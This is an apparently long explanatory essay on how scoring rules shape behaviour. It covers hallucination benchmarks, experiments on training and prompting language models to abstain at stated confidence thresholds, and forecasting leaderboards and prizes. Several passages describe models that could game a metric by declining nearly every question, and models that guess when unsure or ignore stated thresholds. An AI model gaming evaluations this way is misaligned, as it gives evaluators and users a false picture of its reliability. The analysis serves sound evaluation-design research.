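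A model can lower this rate without learning anything by declining more often, and a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original benchmark, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking. None of the three was among the leaders on accuracy or net score. MiniCPM5-1B probably declined nearly every question, since a model of about a billion parameters is unlikely to know many specialist facts and there are few other explanations for a 1% rate.

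Large models can show the same tradeoff. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but was not in the top three on net score, so its accuracy must have been below 50%.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 50. Its rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it had declined, it still makes only 10 errors, but its rate becomes 10 out of 20, or 50%. The divisor shrinks as accuracy grows, so the rate is hard to compare between models with different accuracy.

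### What guessing and silence earn in the composite index

Many readers see AA-Omniscience only as part of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. The net score itself does not enter the index. The benchmark can contribute up to 15 of the index's 100 points:

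index points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

A model that answers every question, with no partial answers, has a hallucination rate of 100% however much it knows, and it earns only 10 points multiplied by its accuracy. A model that answers nothing earns 5 points. The table applies the formula to four imaginary models on 100 questions. The first two are from the earlier example, and the third has a one-in-ten chance of being right on each guess.

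| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60, guesses 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 7.0 |
| Knows 60, declines 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 11.0 |
| Knows 30, guesses 70 | 37 | 63 | 0 | −26 | 3.7 |
| Answers nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5.0 |

A model that guesses on every question must get more than half right to outscore one that answers none. The most accurate of the 36 models tested at the benchmark's launch got 39% right. The weights used to favour abstaining even more. Version 4.0 gave accuracy and non-hallucination 6.25% each, according to VentureBeat, so a model that guessed on every question could not have outscored one that answered none. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% and 4% in June, and the ratio has stayed at two to one.

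A model that never answered would do poorly on the whole index, since it would earn little or nothing on the other eight evaluations. To benefit from silence, a developer would need a model that answered no hard factual questions but still answered the others. The benchmark's instruction to abstain when unsure would make the hard factual questions easy to recognise. But the second row of the table shows that a developer with a capable model gains much more from selective abstention, which the benchmark is supposed to encourage.

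The index uses the hallucination rate, so it has the same problem with the divisor. Consider a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong and 10 declined, roughly the figures for Claude Fable 5.1. It earns about 8.4 index points. If it learned the 10 answers it had declined to give and still got the same 22 questions wrong, its net score would rise from 46 to 56, but its index points would fall to 7.8. Every remaining failure would be an error, so the model would lose all its credit for non-hallucination. Using the net score in the index would remove this anomaly, but would also require choosing a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

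The weights also let gains in accuracy offset extra errors. A rise of 10 percentage points in the hallucination rate lowers the index by half a point, and a gain of 5 points in accuracy restores it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 led the index with 61, even though its hallucination rate had climbed to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

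### Stating the penalty in the prompt

AA-Omniscience has one penalty and leaves models to infer it, whereas Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty in an open rubric. Their 2026 experiment used penalties of 1, 3 and 9, with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The prompt used a different scale, on which a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention the threshold t, so abstaining at the 75% threshold earned 0.75. Multiplying the penalty-based scores by 1 − t and adding t gives this scale, so the best decision on each question is the same.

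According to Moon's summary, before Kalai and colleagues added their consistency check, all four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the stated penalty did influence them. But they still answered too often. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four scored worse than a system that always abstains, because less than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right.

Some newer models may do better. On AA-Omniscience, about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers that were graded right or wrong were right, based on estimated figures. If Artificial Analysis had deducted 9 points for each error, the same answers would have scored about 17 points per 100 questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored about −130. The questions differ from those in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, and the prompt did not mention a penalty of 9, so the comparison shows only that a current model's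 answers can be reliable enough to score higher than abstaining under a heavy penalty.

### Twelve open models and one added line

A model that abstains more often may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than following the threshold. Moon, an independent researcher, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. He used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main comparison covered 500 questions, half from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

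Moon stated the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. In half the conditions he added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the 12 checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
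| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. It also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

Other wording changes also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. The rate was 55% with a line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold, and 9% with a request for brevity.

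Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right stays the same, it should not decline a question at a 50% threshold but answer it at 75%. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the worst did so on 40.1%. Random variation or a change in the model's beliefs between prompts might explain some of these reversals, but in either case the stated threshold would be a poor way to control the model.

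With the added line, decisions were much more consistent, and the abstentions could have been justified by low confidence. A model that estimated nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right would be correct to abstain at all three thresholds. Moon found that such estimates would be too low. He had each checkpoint assess whether its own answer was correct, converted the assessment into a probability using questions with known answers, and had a simple program apply the threshold. At 50%, the program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the checkpoints made the decision themselves under the added line, they answered only 7% of the questions.

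Uncertainty about their knowledge can't be the whole problem, because the checkpoints also struggled when Moon supplied the probability. He showed each one its own answer, told it how likely the answer was to be correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Their average rose to 0.182 when the problem did not include a question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with questions included. Yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the added line changed how often they abstained on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

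These results are strong evidence about the models Moon tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters. They probably understate what larger models can do, since the frontier models in the earlier experiment abstained more at higher thresholds. Still, abstaining more as the threshold rises is easier than applying a given threshold accurately. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

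At the 75% threshold without the added line, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, but OLMo 3 abstained on most questions, while Tulu 3 answered nearly all of them. Scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Moon therefore recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

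### Training models to abstain

Developers can state a penalty for wrong answers in a trained model's prompt, or they can include it in the reward during reinforcement learning. The earlier experiments with TruthRL showed that including it in the reward can reduce guessing. Work from late 2026 shows that such training can easily teach a model to follow one policy for all questions instead of judging each one.

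*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the GSM8K maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. Before this training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so at a penalty of 2.34, answering and abstaining would earn it the same average reward. At a quarter of that value, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times that value, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. The heavy penalty taught the model to stop answering almost entirely, even though it could still have earned points on the problems it found easy.

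Whether the model kept answering depended on whether it became accurate enough for answering to be worthwhile before it learned to abstain. A penalty slightly above the break-even point had almost no effect. The model still answered 94% of the problems because its accuracy passed the new threshold of about 75% within 40 training steps. Under the heaviest penalty, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the 90% threshold, before it stopped answering.

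Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, identify another difficulty with this kind of training. The training program samples several responses to a question, compares each reward with the average of the others, and makes the better responses more likely. In their version, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If all the sampled responses attempt an answer, raising the threshold t lowers every reward by the same amount. The comparison cancels out this change, so the higher threshold affects what the model learns only when some of the samples are abstentions.

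In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B in four ways on 504 trivia questions and tested it at two thresholds for answering, 65% and 85%, that it had not seen in training. None of the changes to the training method produced a consistent gain. Raising the threshold reduced the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, even for models whose training reward had ignored the stated threshold. Making the reward depend on the threshold therefore brought no measurable extra control over how often the models answered.

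A separate checker worked better. Terven and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy to predict whether a proposed answer was right, then released only answers whose predicted probability exceeded the threshold. The checker raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered to 30.9%, from 20.2% with a filter based on the original model's own assessment, and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it still scored lower than abstaining on every question. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to the harder PopQA at a 75% threshold, it released too many answers and also scored lower than abstaining every time.

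Developers would prefer one model that can follow any confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty produces only one balance between errors and unanswered questions. Its method trains for stated confidence targets, and it reports fine-grained control with general abilities largely intact. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) takes a related approach to maths, training a single model on a mix of examples from five reward settings. The reward for abstaining also changes the threshold, even when the penalty for errors stays the same. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tests versions of TruthRL in which a right answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and an abstention scores −0.5, 0 or 0.5, which sets the threshold at 25%, 50% or 75% respectively.

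Moon's training runs are a reason to test such control on thresholds and wordings the model has not seen. He fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions did not match its training rule closely enough. Both versions stopped abstaining when he added a request to keep the reply to a few words. At a 75% threshold, that request raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to at least 93%. The same training gave better results on Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run.

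All these experiments used small models and modest training budgets, so they don't show what a leading developer can achieve. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that such a developer can achieve a lot. The hallucination rate of Google's leading model fell from 88% to 11% in about a year, although the questions changed in between. Google could not have achieved this just by making the model abstain more, since Gemini 4 Carbon still answered most of the questions correctly. It is not known how Google did it, or whether a leaderboard that penalises wrong answers influenced the decision.

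### Users who never state a threshold

An open rubric tells a model how sure it must be before answering, which people rarely do when they use a chatbot. A developer could therefore train a model to follow the rubric when it recognises the standard phrasing, yet leave it just as likely to guess when unsure in ordinary conversation. Moon's results make this a serious worry, because his models' behaviour changed far more with the wording of the prompt than with the threshold.

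A hidden penalty avoids that problem but applies the same trade-off between right and wrong answers to every user. With a penalty of 1, a model gains on average by giving any answer that is 51% likely to be right, which is far too low a bar for the dose of a medicine. The same penalty may be too strict for someone who wants ideas to check. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement similarly distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Ravikumar separates choosing a model from deciding how it should behave in a product. He thinks giving credit for abstention can improve the choice of model but cannot settle how serious an error is in a particular medical or legal setting.

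Open rubrics are more useful for that second decision than the objection suggests. The company that builds a medical service can put a threshold in its instructions even if patients never mention one, and it needs to know whether the model will follow it. But an open rubric can't show how the model behaves without a stated threshold. To measure that, an organiser can ask the questions without mentioning a penalty, then score the same answers at several penalties. On the estimates above, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 8 points when the penalty for an error is 1, and by nearly 150 when it is 9. Readers can then use the ranking that matches how serious an error would be for them.

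## What happens when a ranking rewards answering more questions?

A leaderboard has to compare people who answered different numbers of questions, and how it does this affects how many questions they answer and which ones. Adding up scores favours people who answer a lot, while averaging them favours people who answered a few questions and got lucky. Requiring a minimum number of questions excludes those lucky winners, but people just above the minimum then tend to take their place.

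### Three forecasters and four rankings

Suppose A answers 5 questions with an average score of +40, B answers 40 with an average of +15, and C answers 300 with an average of +4. A score of zero means doing as well as the average participant on the same question.

| Forecaster | Questions | Total | Mean | Mean, minimum of 30 questions | Mean, filled with zeros up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
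| A | 5 | 200 | 40 | not ranked | 5 |
| B | 40 | 600 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 300 | 1,200 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C ranks first by total, A by mean, and B in the last two columns. C's total is twice B's, even though B did nearly four times as well per question. Ranking C first may be right if the organiser wants to reward useful work, because a small improvement on 300 questions can be worth more than a large one on 40. But the total is a poor guide to who would forecast the next question best.

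A's average is hard to trust because luck strongly affects an average of only five questions. If forecasters had no skill and their scores on single questions varied around zero with a standard deviation of 50, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 22 after 5 questions, 8 after 40 and 3 after 300. If 1,000 of them answered five questions each, the luckiest would probably average around +70.

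In *Scores and medals*, Sylvain (2023) explained how Metaculus redesigned its rankings in 2023. When Metaculus ranked users by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Changing the minimum did not help, because people who had answered 1 to 20 more questions than required still dominated the top ranks.

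Those users can't have been aiming for the minimum, since Metaculus tested the rule on forecasts they had already made. Luck is a more likely explanation, because people just above a minimum have the least reliable averages of anyone who qualifies. Announcing the minimum would also give someone with an excellent average after 30 questions a reason to stop there to protect it.

Metaculus chose to fill the gap with zeros. Anyone with fewer than 40 questions received enough imaginary ones, each with a score of 0, to reach 40. If n is the number of questions answered, the ranking score was

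sum of scores / max(n, 40)

Below 40 questions the divisor is fixed, so any question with a positive expected score helps. If A answered a sixth question and scored +10, the plain mean would fall from 40 to 35, but the zero-filled mean would rise from 5 to 5.25. Above 40 the formula becomes an ordinary average. B would lower her score by answering a question on which she expected +10, even though her forecast would be better than most people's. Metaculus recognised that an average could discourage strategic users from joining some questions. It considered letting people decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether it would count.

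Filling with zeros also leaves some advantage to people near the cutoff. For the unskilled forecasters above, the standard deviation of the zero-filled mean is about 3 with 5 questions, 8 with 40 and 3 with 300, so chance affects the score most at exactly 40 questions. Zero-filling does stop people from winning with five lucky answers, and it avoids excluding somebody who is one question short.

### Metaculus's current rules

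Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people mainly by "Points", which roughly combined a comparison with chance and a comparison with other forecasters, using weights that depended on how many people had answered each question. Points rewarded answering many questions and were hard to interpret, so Metaculus separated the two comparisons.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question, it is

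Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

A forecast of 50% earns 0, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The Peer score, also multiplied by 100, compares a forecaster with other forecasters and averages zero across participants.

The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard ranks people by the sum of their Baseline scores. Metaculus presented this as a way to recognise people who forecast on many questions. Baseline scores compare forecasts with chance, which is easy to beat, and by November 2023 the average score on a yes-or-no question was +13. At that rate, answering another 100 questions adds about 1,300 points without any more skill.

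The Peer Accuracy leaderboard ranks people by an average, but its formula has changed since 2023. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the current version counts each question by the share of its lifetime for which the participant had an active forecast. Twenty questions forecast from start to finish count as 20, and 50 questions forecast for half their lifetimes count as 25. Metaculus divides the sum of the Peer scores by this count, or by 30 if the count is below 30. If every forecast stood for its question's full lifetime, A would now score 6.7, and the order would still be B, A, C.

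The change removed a penalty for joining late. Suppose a forecaster has an average score of +20 over 40 questions, then joins another question halfway through and forecasts just as well until it closes. Her score for that question is only +10, because the first half counts as zero. The old average would fall to 19.8, while the new one would stay at 20.

Metaculus still uses totals in tournaments, and it pays prize money in proportion to the square of each participant's total. It says this encourages people to answer every question and to start early. If A, B and C were the only participants with positive totals, C would receive 78% of the prize money, B 20% and A 2%.

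### What copying the crowd earns

A participant who knows nothing about the questions can earn Baseline points by copying the community forecast, which combines everyone's predictions. If that forecast is calibrated, the expected score from copying it is never negative, and averages +3 per question when the forecast is 60%, +28 at 80% and +71 at 95%. Someone who copied the crowd on 300 questions at 80% could expect 8,400 points, while an expert who averaged +60 on 40 questions would have 2,400.

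Metaculus acknowledges that copying the community forecast can produce decent scores, and many of its tournaments hide that forecast at first. For most questions on the site, the hidden period lasts two or three days. A copier who misses the first three days of a 90-day question loses only about 3% of the scoring time. Hiding the forecast for longer would deter copying more but also withhold the crowd's estimate from the public.

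Some evidence suggests that volume could outweigh accuracy under the old Points. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, reported that at least one of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had been less accurate per question than the community forecast. One of the two, himself in the top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community forecast, though this was his opinion and not an experimental result. Sempere and Lawsen also worried that copying would make the community forecast slow to respond to news, because copiers often don't update. But they saw little harm in newcomers starting from the community forecast and adjusting it slightly, since this may improve both the forecast and the newcomers' skill.

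Comparing participants with one another can still reward copying. Suppose three people forecast 40%, 60% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.187, and a copier who reports the mean forecast of 60% scores 0.160. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.387 and 0.360. The copier beats the average score by 0.027 either way, which equals the variance of the three forecasts. Copying the mean therefore beats the average score whenever the forecasters disagree. Sempere and Lawsen proved the general result for Brier scores measured against the average score.

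On a yes-or-no question, however, copying the median forecast earns nothing if scores are measured against the median score, because the person with the middle forecast also has the middle score whatever happens. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for several forecasting sites, replied that copying on its platform earned the same as not forecasting. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give a formula that supports him, since it subtracts the median Brier score for each day.

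Metaculus once had a similar rule for tournaments, which it illustrated with a bot that copied the median and scored exactly zero. But the prize formula multiplied the exponential of the score by the share of the time the participant had been forecasting. The exponential of zero is one, so a bot that forecast the whole time would still have earned a share of the prize. Most people did worse than the community forecast and received negative scores, which many found demoralising. The Peer score gives more people a positive score, usually including anyone who copies the community forecast, because that forecast is better than most of the individual forecasts behind it.

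Sempere and Lawsen point out that under relative scores, a forecaster could also look better by opening puppet accounts and making bad forecasts with them. Sharing useful information hurts a forecaster's relative score, because it helps rivals. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had commented less over time for this reason, especially in tournaments with prizes.

BenRoesch considered low participation a much bigger problem than any flaw in how people choose questions. A new site may reasonably accept some copying if its points bring in people who would otherwise contribute nothing.

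### Trading to look active

Activity can be even less informative on a prediction market. In wash trading, someone trades between accounts they control, or back and forth with a partner. Volume rises, but nobody takes on real risk or reveals an opinion. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that wash trading made up about 25% of the volume over three years on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market. The estimated share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024.

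Traders expected Polymarket to give its users a digital token, and many thought active accounts would receive more. Wash trading would have been a cheap way to appear active. Trading records can show suspicious patterns but not why people traded, so this motive is an inference. If it is correct, expecting a reward for volume was enough to make traders generate a lot of it, before Polymarket had published any formula for distributing the token.

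### Rewarding time spent on a question

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site on Cultivate's platform, rewarded people for keeping a forecast active. It averaged their daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the share of the question's days on which they had a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this rule was not proper, because when a question ended early, the rule counted only the days up to that point. If a 100-day question ended on day 10, a forecaster who had a forecast on all of the first 10 days would receive full credit for participation.

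Their main example is an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it does not happen then, it never will, and the question closes as No after a year. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the remaining 50. If the event happens, the two weeks make up the whole score. If it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. Her expected penalty is

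0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

The lowest point of this curve is at

q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

So someone who believes an event has a 10% chance should report 74%, because that lowers her expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. Measuring her score against the crowd's doesn't change this, because she can't affect the crowd's score, which the site subtracts from hers.

The distortion grows as the early period becomes shorter. If the event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards, the best report is about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they entered the belief as 1 instead of 0.01. Their broader claim is still correct, since the best report approaches 100% as the early period shrinks.

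Their solution is to divide by the question's scheduled length even when it ends early. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 in both cases, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus does the equivalent by entering zeros after an early resolution.

It is less clear how much the flaw changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before a date in April 2021. The early consensus seemed too high, but they doubted that forecasters were exploiting the rule deliberately. Forecasters may have drifted towards such forecasts by treating their scores as feedback, or they may have just expected him to leave. One question isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

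The flaw also mattered for selection, because Good Judgment recruited "superforecasters", its most accurate forecasters, from the site's top 2%. The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during an earlier forecasting programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that other participants had voted against a correction. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

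It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has since corrected its public rule. CSET-Foretell, another site that used the flawed rule, later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. The leaderboards in RAND's archive rank people by relative Brier score.

### Easy and hard questions in AI forecasting

When a ranking uses average Brier scores, choosing questions can matter as much as answering them well. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should answer only when the true probability is below 10% or above 90%, because her expected score on anything in between is worse than 0.09. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen her average, whatever the outcome.

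AI systems face the same problem even when nobody is choosing strategically, because benchmarks that use future events constantly need new questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026) show how much the questions matter in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, without web search or any other context. The table gives Brier scores for four models on questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

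| Model | All questions | Geopolitics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.102 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.229 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.143 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.149 | 0.229 |

Qwen2.5 7B was the worst of the six models overall. But if it had answered only the geopolitics questions, its score of 0.149 would have beaten every other model's overall score. There were only 34 of those questions, so chance probably explains part of the difference. But the Claude models that Li and colleagues compared show a similar pattern. For each one, the gap between its best and worst categories was several times the largest difference between any two of the models.

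They also calculated that a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved Yes, would score about 0.216. The four Claude models beat this baseline by 0.024 to 0.033, Qwen2.5 32B was statistically indistinguishable from it, and Qwen2.5 7B did worse. The comparison is somewhat hard on the models, because nobody would know the exact share of Yes outcomes in advance, but it shows why a score of 0.19 means little without information about the questions.

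Li and colleagues compared each pair of models only on questions that both had answered. Claude Opus 4.6 was worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009, and Qwen2.5 32B was better than the 7B version by 0.024. This precaution was most needed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had usable answers to only 1,152 of about 1,500 questions because the researchers' program could not read the rest. The missing answers seem to have made little difference, since Sonnet 4.6 trailed Sonnet 4.5 by 0.003 on the raw averages and 0.004 on shared questions.

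The models are older and had no access to news, so their scores don't show how well current systems forecast. Sonnet 4.6's training data also extended to January 2026, so it may have seen some of the answers.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Pairing works less well for a public leaderboard, where models released a year apart may have no questions in common. ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, this adjustment reduces the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one.

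For questions built from real-world data series, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model. It treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some random error, then estimates all the numbers together. In this small example, forecasters X and Y have only one question in common:

| Question | X's Brier score | Y's Brier score | Estimated difficulty |
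|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | no forecast | 0.025 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Hard | no forecast | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.225 | |

X has the better raw average, but subtracting the difficulty of each question leaves X's scores 0.025 worse than expected and Y's 0.025 better, so Y ranks first. This result depends entirely on the medium question and on the assumption that Y would have kept the same lead on the other two. A real leaderboard has far more overlapping answers, but its ranking still depends on the assumption that a forecaster's advantage carries over from one set of questions to another. In the Polymarket experiment, models differed in which topics they scored best and worst on, which is a reason for caution about that assumption.

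*The copier line* found from ForecastBench's code that the tournament leaderboard measures the difficulty of a prediction-market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A model that copies that price therefore gets an adjusted score of exactly zero on every market question, which makes copying easy to recognise. A model has improved on the market price only if its adjusted score is below zero, and the superforecasters' was −0.0173.

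The overall score gives equal weight to two sets of questions, market questions and data-series questions. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data-series questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much. A few surprising market outcomes could therefore affect their overall score considerably.

The main dispute is over comparisons between people and models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems are answering entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound because only the adjustment connects the two sets of scores. The adjustment is still much better than comparing raw averages, and Good Judgment calls it a serious attempt to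 solve the problem.

ForecastBench now reports the result as a "Brier Index", which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, when superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. They described it as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that the score on a single question is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, which is the same improper rule as in Metaculus's die example. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake. It doesn't affect the ranking, because ForecastBench takes the square root after averaging the Brier scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

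### What a skipped question costs

Every benchmark also needs a rule for missing forecasts, whether a model declined to answer or its reply was unreadable. Suppose a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.10 reaches a question about an event she thinks is 60% likely, while the crowd's forecast is 80%. If she answers honestly, her expected score on the question is 0.24. The table shows how four rules would affect her decision.

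| Rule for a blank | Expected score for skipping | Improvement from answering |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the average | 0.10, her current average | −0.14 |
| Enter 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Enter the crowd's forecast | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Enter the worst possible score | 1.00 | 0.76 |

If a ranking ignores unanswered questions, a forecaster has a reason to skip any question harder than her usual ones. If it gives unanswered questions the worst possible score, even a completely uninformed forecast is worth entering. Schuler and colleagues proposed a rule of the second kind, with the maximum penalty for every day on which a person had no forecast. It would encourage people to start early, but it would also fill the site with forecasts from people who know nothing about the question.

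Entering the crowd's forecast for skipped questions gives the most useful incentive of the four. A forecaster who answers expects to gain the square of the difference between her forecast and the crowd's, so she has most reason to answer where she thinks the crowd is most wrong. Sempere and Lawsen suggested this rule for human forecasters but noted that it would not reward the first people to forecast. ForecastBench's code includes an "Imputed Forecaster" whose forecasts match the market price on every resolved market question. If those forecasts replace missing ones, as the name suggests, a model that skips a market question gets the same score as one that copies the market.

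Some comparisons instead require a minimum share of questions answered. In one tournament for AI forecasting bots, Metaculus compared professional forecasters with the 32 bots that had answered more than half of the questions, after weighting. This excludes bots with only a few lucky forecasts. But if the comparison used plain averages, a developer could still improve a bot's result by having it skip the hardest 40% of the questions.

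## Why does a prize for first place reward overconfident forecasts?

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is the best strategy only for participants who want the best expected score. Someone competing for a single prize wants to finish first, and because finishing last is no worse for her than finishing second, she can take risks that worsen her average score. MacKay (2025) explains the general reason in *Who has the best probabilities*, which is that a nonlinear function of a proper score is usually improper. Even a bonus for passing a target score would give a weather forecaster a reason to misreport.

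Many contests reward rank anyway. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted film ratings, and the Good Judgment Project paid for its superforecasters to travel to a conference. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

### Two forecasters who both believe 70%

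Suppose two forecasters both think an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the one with the better Brier score wins the only prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 71% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 70%, while her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. Her rival then has the same reason to report 72%, and so on until both report 100%. Neither can then go higher, and one who went lower would win only if the event did not happen, which has a 30% chance.

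Each forecaster again wins half the time, so neither has gained anything, but their expected Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.30. The organiser can also no longer tell whether they believed 70% or 95%. Switching to the log score would not help because, although it gives a wrong 100% forecast an infinite penalty, the loser gets nothing however badly she loses.

A prize for first place also rewards exaggeration when forecasters' beliefs differ. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90% while the other still reports 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

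Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this kind of contest in 2007. In their model, two forecasters predict a single event, and each wants some mixture of a payment based on a proper score and a bonus for coming first. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary of the result, forecasters who care about their relative rank typically want to report probabilities more extreme than the ones they believe.

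The bonus need not be large. In the 70% example, suppose each forecaster pays a fine in dollars equal to her Brier score, and the winner receives a bonus of B dollars. When both report 100%, one of them could go back to 70% and save 9 cents on average, but her chance of winning would fall from 50% to 30%. She will stay at 100% if

0.2 × B ≥ 0.09

so any bonus of 45 cents or more is enough, although the fine itself can be as high as a dollar. A smaller bonus does not restore honesty either. If both reported 70%, each could still gain by going slightly above the other.

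### When there are many rivals

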